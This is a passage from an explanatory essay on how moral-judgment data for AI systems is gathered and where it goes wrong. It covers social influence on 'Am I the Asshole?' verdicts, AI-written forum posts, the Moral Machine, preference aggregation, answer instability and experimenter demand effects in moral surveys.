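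The team then recruited 2,159 adults online and gave each of them two of the posts. Participants first gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it on a four-point scale. They next saw, by random assignment, how many forum users agreed and disagreed with them, how certain each side was, or both. A control group saw neither and instead chose a topic label for the post. Everyone then gave a second verdict and confidence rating.

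Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed sides or became less confident, and as strengthened if the participant kept the same verdict and became more confident. They measured strengthening only in the 1,924 judgments that started below full confidence.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How divided the forum was | 15.9% | 25.9% |
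| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Seeing the division tripled the rate at which people's judgments weakened, even though the displays contained no arguments or new facts about the quarrel. The 15.9 percent includes people who kept their verdict but felt less sure, so a smaller share changed sides.

Participants' judgments weakened more often when they were in the minority. Among those who saw only the division, 27.3 percent of minority judgments weakened, compared with 7.9 percent of majority judgments. The team did not assign anyone to the minority, so people with unusual views may have been less sure of them from the start. But in a model that accounted for initial confidence, judgments still weakened more often when more of the forum disagreed.

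Certainty had less consistent effects. When participants saw only how certain each side was, 18.5 percent of judgments weakened if the other side was more certain, and 5.3 percent if it was not. When they could also see how opinion was divided, participants in the majority still weakened their judgments less often if their own side was at least as certain (4.0 versus 11.7 percent). For those in the minority, relative certainty made little difference (18.1 versus 20.3 percent). Some participants rejected the information altogether, including one who wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

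These results count against treating forum verdicts as independent votes. The earlier calculation about eight commenters, in which chance alone sometimes reversed the majority, assumed that they judged independently. If they influence one another, a large number of comments contains less information than it seems to. Suppose that any two verdicts on the same post have a correlation of ρ because of this influence. Then *n* verdicts are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 verdicts and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 17. (The 0.05 is an illustration, since the experiment does not supply an estimate.)

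Social influence could also make a thread look more unanimous than its readers are, if commenters in the minority switch sides or stay silent. Datasets that record the level of consensus, such as Russo and colleagues', would then understate disagreement. Chen and colleagues avoided votes partly because they think votes pile up on the majority verdict through "social cascading effects", though they did not measure this.

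The experiment does not show how large the effect is on the forum. Participants saw percentages and rows of small human icons, whereas a live thread has arguments, jokes and a ranking. They also committed to a verdict before seeing anyone else's. A commenter who reads the top reply first may be easier to influence, but commenters also choose which posts to answer, and people with firm opinions may be the ones who comment. The team deliberately chose divided posts, and in 105 of the 135 the minority had between 30 and 50 percent of the verdicts. Showing people a result before repeating the question may itself hint that they should reconsider, which is a general problem with surveys.

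The experiment also doesn't show that influence makes judgments worse. Someone who learns that most people disagree with her may think again and notice something she missed. Chen and colleagues measured only whether judgments changed, and they point out that most of these dilemmas have no answer that anyone could check. The problem for a developer is that a verdict someone gave after seeing 300 others partly reflects those others, and the dataset usually doesn't show how much.

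### Invented and AI-written posts

Xi and Singh warn that some writers may invent stories to provoke outrage. Moderators delete posts they believe are untrue, but a plausible invention looks like any other post, and nobody seems to have counted how many inventions remain.

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have also been able to use a chatbot to write or polish a story. No one appears to have published a measurement of this for "Am I the Asshole?" itself, but La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, ran an automatic detector on 2.1 million long posts made between 2022 and 2024 on 51 Reddit forums, including r/AITAH, a sister forum. They grouped r/AITAH with 17 other support forums. The highest share of AI-written posts on any forum in this group in any quarter was 4.16 percent, on a forum where people describe their own blunders.

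That figure is deliberately low, because the team flagged a text only if the detector scored it at least 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubled their estimates. On r/AITAH, readers gave flagged posts somewhat higher scores than human-written ones in four of the quarters. Flagged posts got lower reader scores on four of the five other forums where scores clearly differed.

More recent figures are higher. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of a forum for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, applied a commercial detector called Pangram to 100 random posts from each year. Pangram flagged none from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025 as wholly or partly AI-written. With a sample of 100, the true share for 2025 could be from about 14 to 30 percent. Pangram flagged no posts from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing.

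According to Pangram's own data, reported by The Decoder, 13 percent of Reddit posts longer than 250 words were fully AI-generated between April and June 2026. The data reflect what users of the company's browser extension read, not a random sample of Reddit. In a breakdown reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, 11.6 percent of posts that started a thread were AI-written, while 98.1 percent of replies were human-written.

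If the same is true of "Am I the Asshole?", some of the quarrels never happened, but the verdicts are still mostly human opinions. A human verdict on an invented quarrel is a moral judgment much like an answer to a vignette, but without the controlled variation that makes vignettes useful. A detector also can't distinguish an invented story from a true one that the writer asked a chatbot to tidy up, and the tidying may matter if wording affects blame. The posts in *Scruples* and in Nguyen and colleagues' collection predate ChatGPT, but those that van Nuenen and Sachdeva gathered in 2025 do not.

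### What researchers can correct

Researchers can partly correct for selection when they know how it works. If they know the ages of the people who judged, they can give more weight to underrepresented age groups. Betti and colleagues used matching to remove much of an apparent gender bias without running an experiment. To avoid social influence, researchers can keep the forum's posts and have new readers judge them independently, as Chen and colleagues did in the first step of their experiment. Using only posts from before November 2022 avoids nearly all AI-written text, but the collection will become more dated over time.

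These corrections work only on cases that the forum contains. A researcher can give a rare kind of post ten times the weight, but cannot reweight posts that are absent because moderators remove the subject or because nobody is unsure that the act was wrong. The forum also lacks the brother's account of the loan. Someone has to write these cases and ask people about them to find out what they think.

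## Surveys built to measure moral preferences

Researchers who write their own cases can include situations that a forum lacks, and they can randomly vary the details to measure how much each one affects people's judgments.

### What random variation buys

In the loan survey, random assignment gives small and large loans the same mix of relatives and needs, on average. Suppose respondents condemn 60 percent of refusals to lend 200 dollars and 25 percent of refusals to lend 20,000 dollars. The difference of 35 percentage points is the effect of the loan amount with the other features held equal. Survey researchers call this method conjoint analysis, and it can measure the effects of several features at once.

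The 35 points are an average, and the effect may vary widely depending on who is asking. The amount might shift condemnation by 55 points when a brother asks, 35 when a half-brother asks and 15 when a cousin does. A survey that included only brothers would then give 55. If most real requests come from brothers, 55 is the more useful number, even though both surveys are equally well controlled.

### The Moral Machine

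The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, a game-like website described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Users saw a driverless car that could not avoid a fatal accident. It could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Between June 2016 and December 2017, 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions.

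Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve focused on six features of the potential victims, two on each: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In these twelve, the computer also randomised whether the car would have to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth was entirely random. The twelve came from about 26 million possibilities, so almost nobody saw the same one twice.

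Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%, a difference of 49 percentage points. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally, and had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status.

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Users in the "Southern" cluster, made up mostly of Latin American countries, had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

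The sample was self-selected. Most users who gave their details were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college, and only 27 percent were women. To see how much this mattered, the team reweighted the American users to match the US population in gender, age, income and education. All the effects kept their direction and order except the small one for passengers versus pedestrians. That is reassuring about those four characteristics, but people who choose to visit a website about whom a car should kill may also differ from the public in ways that reweighting can't correct.

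The dilemmas were also simpler than those a car would face. Users knew for certain who would die and whether each person was, say, a doctor or a criminal. Awad and colleagues admit that this certainty is technologically unrealistic and that it is hard to estimate how often such dilemmas occur. The effects are averages over computer-generated crashes and might be different for real crashes.

### Features that many people would exclude

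Some people think that a car should not take social status into account at all, but the Moral Machine gives users no way to say so directly. They could ignore status and decide on other grounds, and if everyone did that, the measured effect of status would be zero. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars should make no distinctions based on personal features such as age.

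Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can choose equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed to treat groups that differed in one feature, such as gender. About half the participants had to choose which group the car should kill. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7 percent of those who had to choose saved the women, while 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

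In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. They argued that the third option was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it did not use the word "kill", and that one could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, they worded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7 percent wanted them to ignore status. On lawfulness, a narrow majority (53.1 percent) now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

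Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that users could set after the 13 dilemmas, one for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the lawful remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality, which fits the weak effects in the dilemmas. Status was the exception, because users had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equality.

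The status result is the strongest evidence for Bigman and Gray's objection, because it comes from the Moral Machine's own users. The evidence on age is more mixed. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of children and elderly people, while the slider users still favoured the young. However, each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference from the dilemmas, which may have kept some people near their earlier answers. A forced choice measures which way people lean if a feature counts, so researchers have to ask separately whether it should count.

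Even a survey that asked both questions would only measure what people prefer. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that no conclusion about what is ethical follows from facts about people's preferences. If a culture placed less value on the lives of an ethnic minority, a good survey would measure this accurately, and a car that followed the survey would be unjust. Awad and colleagues think policymakers should know what the public prefers, partly to prepare for a backlash, but need not follow it.

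### From choices to scores

An AI system will meet cases that no respondent saw, so researchers turn the choices into a model that can predict new ones. The usual approach is to give each option a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

u(A) = w₁ × (feature 1 of A) + w₂ × (feature 2 of A) + ...

The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to choose the option with the higher one:

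P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and researchers have often used it to study which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Suppose 70 percent of answers favour patient A over patient B. The formula then gives a score difference of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. The table shows one set of invented weights that would produce this difference.

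| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Contribution to u(A) − u(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.10 per year | 20 | 10 | +1.00 |
| Dependents | 0.35 each | 1 | 2 | −0.35 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0.10 per year | 5 | 3 | +0.20 |
| Total | | | | +0.85 |

In practice researchers start with thousands of choices between different pairs, and a computer searches for the weights that make those choices most probable. They can then use the weights to predict the answer for a new pair. If patient A stood to gain 15 years instead of 20, the difference would fall to 0.35 and the predicted share choosing A to about 59 percent.

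A choice share of 70 to 30 does not mean that people value patient A's life 2.3 times as much as patient B's. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, criticize a kidney study from around the same time for using choice probabilities as if they measured how much society benefits from treating each patient.

The same difference of 0.85 can also describe a group in which everyone leans slightly towards patient A, choosing A on 70 percent of occasions, or one in which 70 percent of people are certain about A and 30 percent are equally certain about B. A model of the pooled answers cannot distinguish weak agreement from firm disagreement, so researchers need a separate model for each person.

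### One decision from many people

Noothigattu and colleagues built such models from Moral Machine data and combined them into a system that could choose for a car. They had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of options.
2. Learn a model of each voter's preferences from the answers.
3. Combine the individual models into a single summary model.
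4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to work out how the voters would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

They used a formula similar to the one above, but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. For the first step, they suggested collecting a few dozen comparisons per voter, but the Moral Machine data contain an average of only 14, which is few for estimating how one person weighs nine features.

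Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that with their summary model the choice of rule in the fourth step hardly matters. The option with the highest score in the model wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the work by defining one option as beating another if a majority prefers it, and the highest-scoring option still won.

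However, the votes in these results come from the summary model, not from the voters themselves. The third step largely determines the results because it takes a simple average of everyone's weights, which merges real disagreements between voters into a single set. In the fourth step, the simulated voters differ from one another only by random variation.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this averaging affects a minority. They modeled a population of two groups, each with its own shared set of weights, and measured how often the averaged weights produce the minority's preferred choice when the groups disagree. The minority gets its choice in a smaller share of these disagreements than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' weights diverge.

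Their formulas imply that a 30 percent minority that disagrees with the majority on half of all cases would win about 26 percent of the disputes, but only about 13 percent if the two groups disagreed on five cases in six. When the two groups' weights are nearly opposite, part of the majority's weights cancels most of the minority's, and the average ends up close to what the majority wanted.

This comparison favours averaging in one respect, because the 70 percent would win every dispute if people voted on each case directly. But the system's "collective decision" can differ from a real vote. In about a quarter of the disputes in the milder example, the car would do what 70 percent of people reject.

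Participants who know that their answers will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always report weights that cancel out the minority's. If both groups report strategically, there may be no stable outcome, but if there is one, the majority wins every dispute. One alternative is to draw a voter at random and follow that person's ranking. A 30 percent minority would then win 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying, but two identical accidents could end differently.

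### Asking the same question again

These methods assume that people would give the same answer tomorrow. Most surveys include each question only once, so they cannot test this. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. Almost everyone agreed about some of the repeated pairs, while others were controversial. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeats harder to recognise.

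They ran two studies with different patient features. Many participants dropped out, and the analysis includes only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers measured how often each person made their more common choice. This figure was at least 99 percent on the uncontroversial pairs. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, it was between 86 and 88 percent, so about one answer in eight went against the person's usual choice. The paper's abstract puts the share of such answers at 10 to 18 percent across the two studies. Only five of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

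If a person gives her usual answer to a question 86 percent of the time, her answers on two occasions will differ about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A survey that asks her once has a 14 percent chance of recording the answer she usually rejects.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. People changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. This fits the formula above, in which a small score difference means a probability near 50 percent. In such cases, the person may be torn or may not mind which patient gets the kidney.

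The team also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. As a baseline, they fitted models to the answers of an imaginary person who always applied the same rule.

| Models compared (larger study) | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Different sessions of the imaginary consistent person | 88.6% |
| Different sessions of the same real person | 79.6% |
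| Different real people | 73.4% |

The baseline falls short of 100 percent because 60 answers are too few to recover even a fixed rule exactly. Compared with that baseline, real people were noticeably inconsistent, and they agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than they agreed with one another. The samples were small and American, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so doctors or patients making real decisions might be more consistent.

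### Correcting for noise

If researchers know how often answers flip, they can estimate what the result would have been without the flips. Suppose that a share *t* of people truly prefer patient A, and that each answer has a 10 percent chance of flipping at random. The observed share for A then consists of A's supporters whose answers did not flip and B's supporters whose answers did:

0.70 = 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*)

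This gives *t* = 0.75, so an observed 70 percent implies a true 75 percent. The score difference rises from 0.85 to 1.10. Random flips pull every result towards an even split, which makes preferences look weaker and disagreement look greater than they are. They do not change which side has the majority, as long as the sample is large and fewer than half of the answers flip. A developer who trains on majority labels can therefore mostly ignore random flips, but a developer who trains on the full distribution of answers must account for them.

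The correction fails if the flip rate varies between cases, as it did in Boerstler and colleagues' study. On one easy pair, 99.5 percent of answers favoured the same patient. Correcting that figure for a 10 percent flip rate would put the share of people who truly preferred that patient at an impossible 112 percent. Researchers therefore need to repeat both easy and hard questions and estimate a separate flip rate for each kind. Forum data are little help here because commenters rarely judge the same post twice.

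### What a weighted sum leaves out

Some people change their answers because their opinions change. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their decisions. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee. They discussed which features of a patient should matter, then chose between patients in three pairs, two of which came from the controversial cases in Boerstler and colleagues' study. Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. One first said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, but later treated them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some judgments, and a few of them wanted more information about the patients.

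Half of the participants also used thresholds or similar transformations, which a weighted sum does not capture. In the table above, a second dependent adds as much to the score as the first. But one participant thought that losing a parent was an enormous harm whether one child or two suffered it, and so cared only whether a patient had any dependents. The interviewers had mentioned that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several participants counted time on the waiting list only once it approached that range.

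For other participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said that dependents should matter only if they or the patient were young. Some ignored a feature when the two patients differed only slightly on it. A weighted sum cannot do this, because even a tiny difference changes the score.

Modellers can add terms for thresholds and combinations, but the number of terms grows quickly. The six features in the interviews form 15 pairs, each of which might need its own weight. The extra terms may also improve predictions less than the interviews suggest. The interviewers did not measure how well a weighted sum would have predicted participants' choices, and when they described several strategies, many participants picked the one with weights as closest to their own, though none could say exactly what the weights were. People may also describe their reasoning as tidier than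 it was. The interviews are better evidence that a model can predict a choice correctly without matching the person's reasoning, which matters if patients or doctors want to know why the system chose as it did.

### Choosing the next question

More complicated models need more answers, and respondents get tired. Active learning gets more information from each answer by choosing the next question based on the previous ones. Suppose a respondent's answers so far imply that she values one dependent at between two and ten extra years of life. The researcher would learn nothing from asking her to weigh a dependent against 20 years, but asking about six years would halve the range whichever way she answered.

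The method relies on the earlier answers being right. If the respondent's answer to the six-year question was a slip, or if she changes her mind later, the questions that follow will cover the wrong half. They also concentrate on close calls, where Boerstler and colleagues found people least consistent.

To test how much this matters, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, gave simulated respondents known preferences, asked each one up to 50 questions, and measured how well the resulting model predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons. They compared two active learning methods with asking random questions, under three kinds of adverse conditions.

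In the first set of simulations, the respondent's preferences changed partway through. The better of the two methods uses Bayesian statistics to pick the most informative question. With five features, it usually recovered from the change and overtook random questioning. With ten features and a late or drastic change, both methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse.

In the second set, the model was still a weighted sum, but the respondents used if-then rules, combinations of features, or information that the researcher had not recorded. Active learning kept an advantage when this mismatch was small, but lost most or all of it when the mismatch was large.

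The third set added two kinds of noise. When respondents had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes when the options were close, the Bayesian method still outperformed randomly chosen questions. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, it outperformed them only if the variation was small.

These are computer simulations in which the researchers chose the size of the changes and the noise, so they do not show that active learning fails with people. But the kidney studies found some degree of all three problems in real respondents, which is a good reason to include some random and repeated questions in any survey that uses the method. The repeats would show how much people waver, and the random questions would show whether the model predicts cases it did not select.

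### Asking the public to set an AI's costs

The Moral Machine survey asked about accidents that may be very rare. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public how a driverless car should label what its camera records, a decision the car makes constantly. The team included university researchers and staff of Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD.

The software in such a car assigns probabilities to the things an object might be. In one of the paper's examples, it gives a patch of the image a 60 percent chance of being street and a 40 percent chance of being a dog. The standard rule is to pick the likelier label, here "street", which treats all mistakes as equally bad. But suppose that mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the label "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "dog", so the car should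 act as if a dog were there.

Someone has to decide how bad each mistake is, and engineers who use the standard rule do so, perhaps without noticing. Between June 2019 and November 2020, Chan and colleagues collected 5,045 proposals through an online survey that showed people objects from street scenes and asked how serious it would be to confuse one category with another. The answers differed between men and women, and between people who took a passenger's point of view and those who took that of someone outside the car. These differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software would detect pedestrians at a distance critical for safety.

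This question is closer to the target cases than a trolley problem, because the answers are numbers the software can use directly. It is also harder to answer well, because setting the numbers high enough to catch every pedestrian would make the car brake for many things that are not pedestrians, and a respondent who rates one mistake at a time may not see that trade-off. Chan and colleagues present the survey as a way to study the problem. They neither recommend nor advise against using the public's numbers in real cars, and they leave open who should set the numbers.

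## Demand characteristics and the wording of moral questions

People who answer a survey know that a researcher will read their answers. Some may try to work out what the researcher hopes to find and give answers that support it. The cues that let them do this are called demand characteristics, and Orne argued in 1962 that no experiment on people can be free of them.

### The experiment as a social situation

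Psychologists borrowed the experiment from physics, but people, unlike physical objects, wonder why they are being studied. Orne saw a psychology experiment as a social situation in which experimenter and subject both know their roles. In one informal trial, acquaintances who had agreed to do an experimenter a favour typically asked "Why?" when told to do five push-ups, while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?"

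For his research on hypnosis, Orne needed a task so dull that unhypnotised people would soon refuse to continue. A colleague gave each volunteer a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each sheet, took away the volunteer's watch and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. In a harsher version, volunteers drew a card after finishing each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. Most still kept going for several hours, and afterwards said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. Each group had only three or four people, so these trials illustrate how compliant participants can be but don't measure it.

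Orne thought that participants want science to succeed and so try to be "good subjects". They look for the purpose of the study and then, largely without meaning to, behave in a way that supports it. He suspected that cues to this purpose influence participants most when the cues are clear but not obvious, because someone who notices what the researcher wants may overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

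Orne's laboratory also ran a more controlled test. Other researchers had reported that people behaved strangely when cut off from sights and sounds. Orne's team left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich, so nobody was deprived of sights or sounds. One group had a red "panic button", while the experimenters gave the other group no button and told its members that they were only a control group. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although only six of the differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

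Corneille and Lush (2022), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, divide the process into awareness of the hypothesis, motivation to comply with it, and a strategy for doing so. A respondent in the loan survey would have to notice that the amount keeps changing, want the study to work, and find a way to help. She might overstate how wrong it is to refuse a small loan, or she might picture a more desperate brother until the refusal did seem worse to her. Corneille and Lush stress that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences, so a respondent can give a biased answer sincerely.

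### Pleasing the researcher and looking good

Social desirability bias, unlike demand characteristics, is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, whatever the researcher's hypothesis. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) points out that the answer that looks good may or may not be the one the researcher wants.

The two biases would affect the loan survey differently. A respondent who wants to seem generous might condemn every refusal, which would raise the ratings for all 27 versions. One who wants to confirm that the amount matters would condemn refusals to lend small amounts more and refusals to lend large amounts less. The biases can also conflict. If a respondent suspects that the study is meant to show how selfish people are, she cannot both help the researcher and look kind.

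### Telling people the hypothesis

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling only some participants the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson did this when they repeated five published political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, they read about a welfare claimant who was either unlucky or lazy.

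For each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson compared the size of the effect between people who had read the hypothesis and people who had not. On average, knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference. In one survey, they gave some people the usual hypothesis and others its opposite, and neither group's answers moved reliably towards the hypothesis it had read.

They then offered some participants a bonus of 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about attacking a hostile country, and by a borderline 5 points in the welfare experiment. It had no detectable effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Evidently, some people can produce the expected result but do so only when paid.

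One weakness of these tests is that many participants ignored the information. About a third of those who weren't told the hypothesis could pick it from a list afterwards. In the first two surveys, stating it outright raised that share by only 10 to 22 points. If the statement made an extra 20 percent of people aware of the hypothesis, and the effect were 10 points larger among them, the overall effect would grow by only 2 points, which would be easy to miss in a survey.

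Mummolo and Peterson partly addressed this by looking at people who had guessed one experiment's hypothesis on their own. In the next experiment, the effect was 6 points larger among these people than among the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that even if the difference was real, it would inflate a typical effect by only 2 or 3 points.

### Asking some people to answer high and others low

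In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth openly ask some participants to give higher answers than they normally would, and others to give lower ones. The unbiased average should then lie between the averages of the two groups. The method assumes that people shift their answers in the direction the researchers ask for, and that an open request shifts them at least as far as any hint in an ordinary study would.

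One of their 11 tasks was the dictator game, in which a participant divides a dollar with a stranger. With a weak cue, the researchers said they expected people to give more, or less, than they normally would. Participants gave 38 cents on average when the cue was to give more and 32 when it was to give less. With a strong cue, the researchers said that giving more, or less, would be doing them a favour, and the averages were 43 and 25 cents. In a follow-up, people played once without a cue and then again with a strong one. Of the 265 people asked to give more, 179 did and only 7 gave less, which supports the first assumption.

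Across the 11 tasks, the weak cues produced small ranges, averaging 0.13 standard deviations. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025) combined 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues. Responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the effects varied between studies. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design normally deals with the problem, that bounding works well when doubts remain, and that the likely impact is limited.

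### Differences and levels

That conclusion is mostly about whether demand can mislead researchers about effects. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested this by imagining a dishonest researcher who tries to erase a well-known result. The researcher uses the strong cue to ask for low answers in the condition where answers should be high, and for high answers in the other. With 236 undergraduates and two online samples, this did not erase or reverse any of the three effects they targeted. It did create a false difference where none should exist, but only in the larger online samples.

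Economists usually want to know whether an effect exists and which way it goes. A developer labeling a moral case needs the level of approval itself, and has no second condition to subtract to cancel out a shared bias. Suppose that, without any bias, 46 percent of people would condemn refusing a relative 200 dollars and 21 percent would condemn refusing 20,000 dollars. An economist would usually need to know only that condemnation falls as the sum rises, but the developer needs an accurate percentage for each case.

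| | Condemn refusing $200 | Condemn refusing $20,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 46% | 21% | 25 points |
| People want to look generous | 54% | 29% | 25 points |
| People want to confirm that the amount matters | 49% | 18% | 31 points |

In the second row, the bias adds 8 points to both figures. A researcher studying the effect of the amount still measures it correctly, but the majority label for the small loan changes from "acceptable" to "wrong". In the third row, the researcher overestimates the effect by 6 points, while both majority labels stay correct. A developer who trains on the full distribution of answers would get inaccurate labels in both rows.

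A bias present in both conditions doesn't always cancel when they are compared. One of de Quidt and colleagues' tasks measured how hard people worked, with or without a one-cent bonus. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, average effort without the bonus went from 0.26 under strong cues to work less to 0.41 under strong cues to work more. With the bonus, it went only from 0.45 to 0.49. The bonus would appear to raise effort by 0.19 if the researchers had asked everyone to work less, but by 0.09 if they had asked everyone to work more. A moral survey could have the same problem if people adjust their answers more on cases they don't feel strongly about.

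### A direct test with a moral dilemma

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested whether telling people what the researchers expect shifts their answers to a moral scenario. They asked 752 American adults to imagine being a veterinarian who infects animals with deadly diseases for research that will probably save more animals in the future, and to decide whether to quit. Beforehand, a third of the participants read that the researchers expected people to be more likely to quit than they normally would, a third read that they expected people to be less likely to, and a third read nothing about the researchers' expectations.

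| What participants read | Thought the hypothesis was that people would quit | Chose to quit |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to quit | 85% | 58% |
| Nothing | 61% | 55% |
| Less likely to quit | 32% | 53% |

The cues barely changed people's decisions, and the differences were not statistically significant. The cues did change people's beliefs about the hypothesis far more than in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, so inattention is a less likely explanation. The team had planned to validate a method for reducing demand effects, but found no such effects.

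This experiment is the most relevant evidence for moral labels, and it is fairly reassuring. But with about 250 people in each group, the 5-point gap between the two cued groups has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4 to 14 points. Woodley and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling this experiment with a dictator game and a study of political attitudes. They concluded that demand effects in such studies are unlikely to exceed 0.20 standard deviations in either direction.

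Psychologists call an effect of that size small, but it can change a label. By the conversion Woodley and colleagues use, a shift of 0.20 standard deviations would raise condemnation from 45 to 54 percent, reversing the majority. On a case that 90 percent of people condemn, the same shift would add only about 3 points. Any remaining demand effect is therefore mainly a problem for disputed cases.

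The experiment also covers only one dilemma, which asks people what they would do themselves, whereas most moral labels record judgments of someone else's act. The participants were experienced survey-takers who may already have had firm views about animal suffering, and the cues put no moral pressure on them. On more personal subjects, cues may even push answers in the opposite direction. In a study that Woodley and colleagues describe, regular players of violent video games understated their aggression when they thought researchers wanted to link it to the games.

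The experiment also doesn't test for social desirability bias. If people choose the option that makes them look kind, they presumably do so in all three groups, so comparing the groups can't reveal the bias. Experiments that compare imagined choices with real ones, such as whether to hurt someone for money, are better suited to detecting it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the strong cue on moral scenarios, or of either cue across a large set of cases like those used to train AI models. A developer could run such a test on a sample of cases by asking some respondents for high answers and others for low answers. If the majority verdict on a case differs between the two groups, a single majority label for that case is hard to defend.

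### Which moral word to use

Even respondents who don't want to please anyone have to answer the question as the researcher worded it. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people 15 short scenarios and asked how far they agreed that each act was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. Each person saw the same one of these words in every scenario, and half the participants saw "morally" before it.

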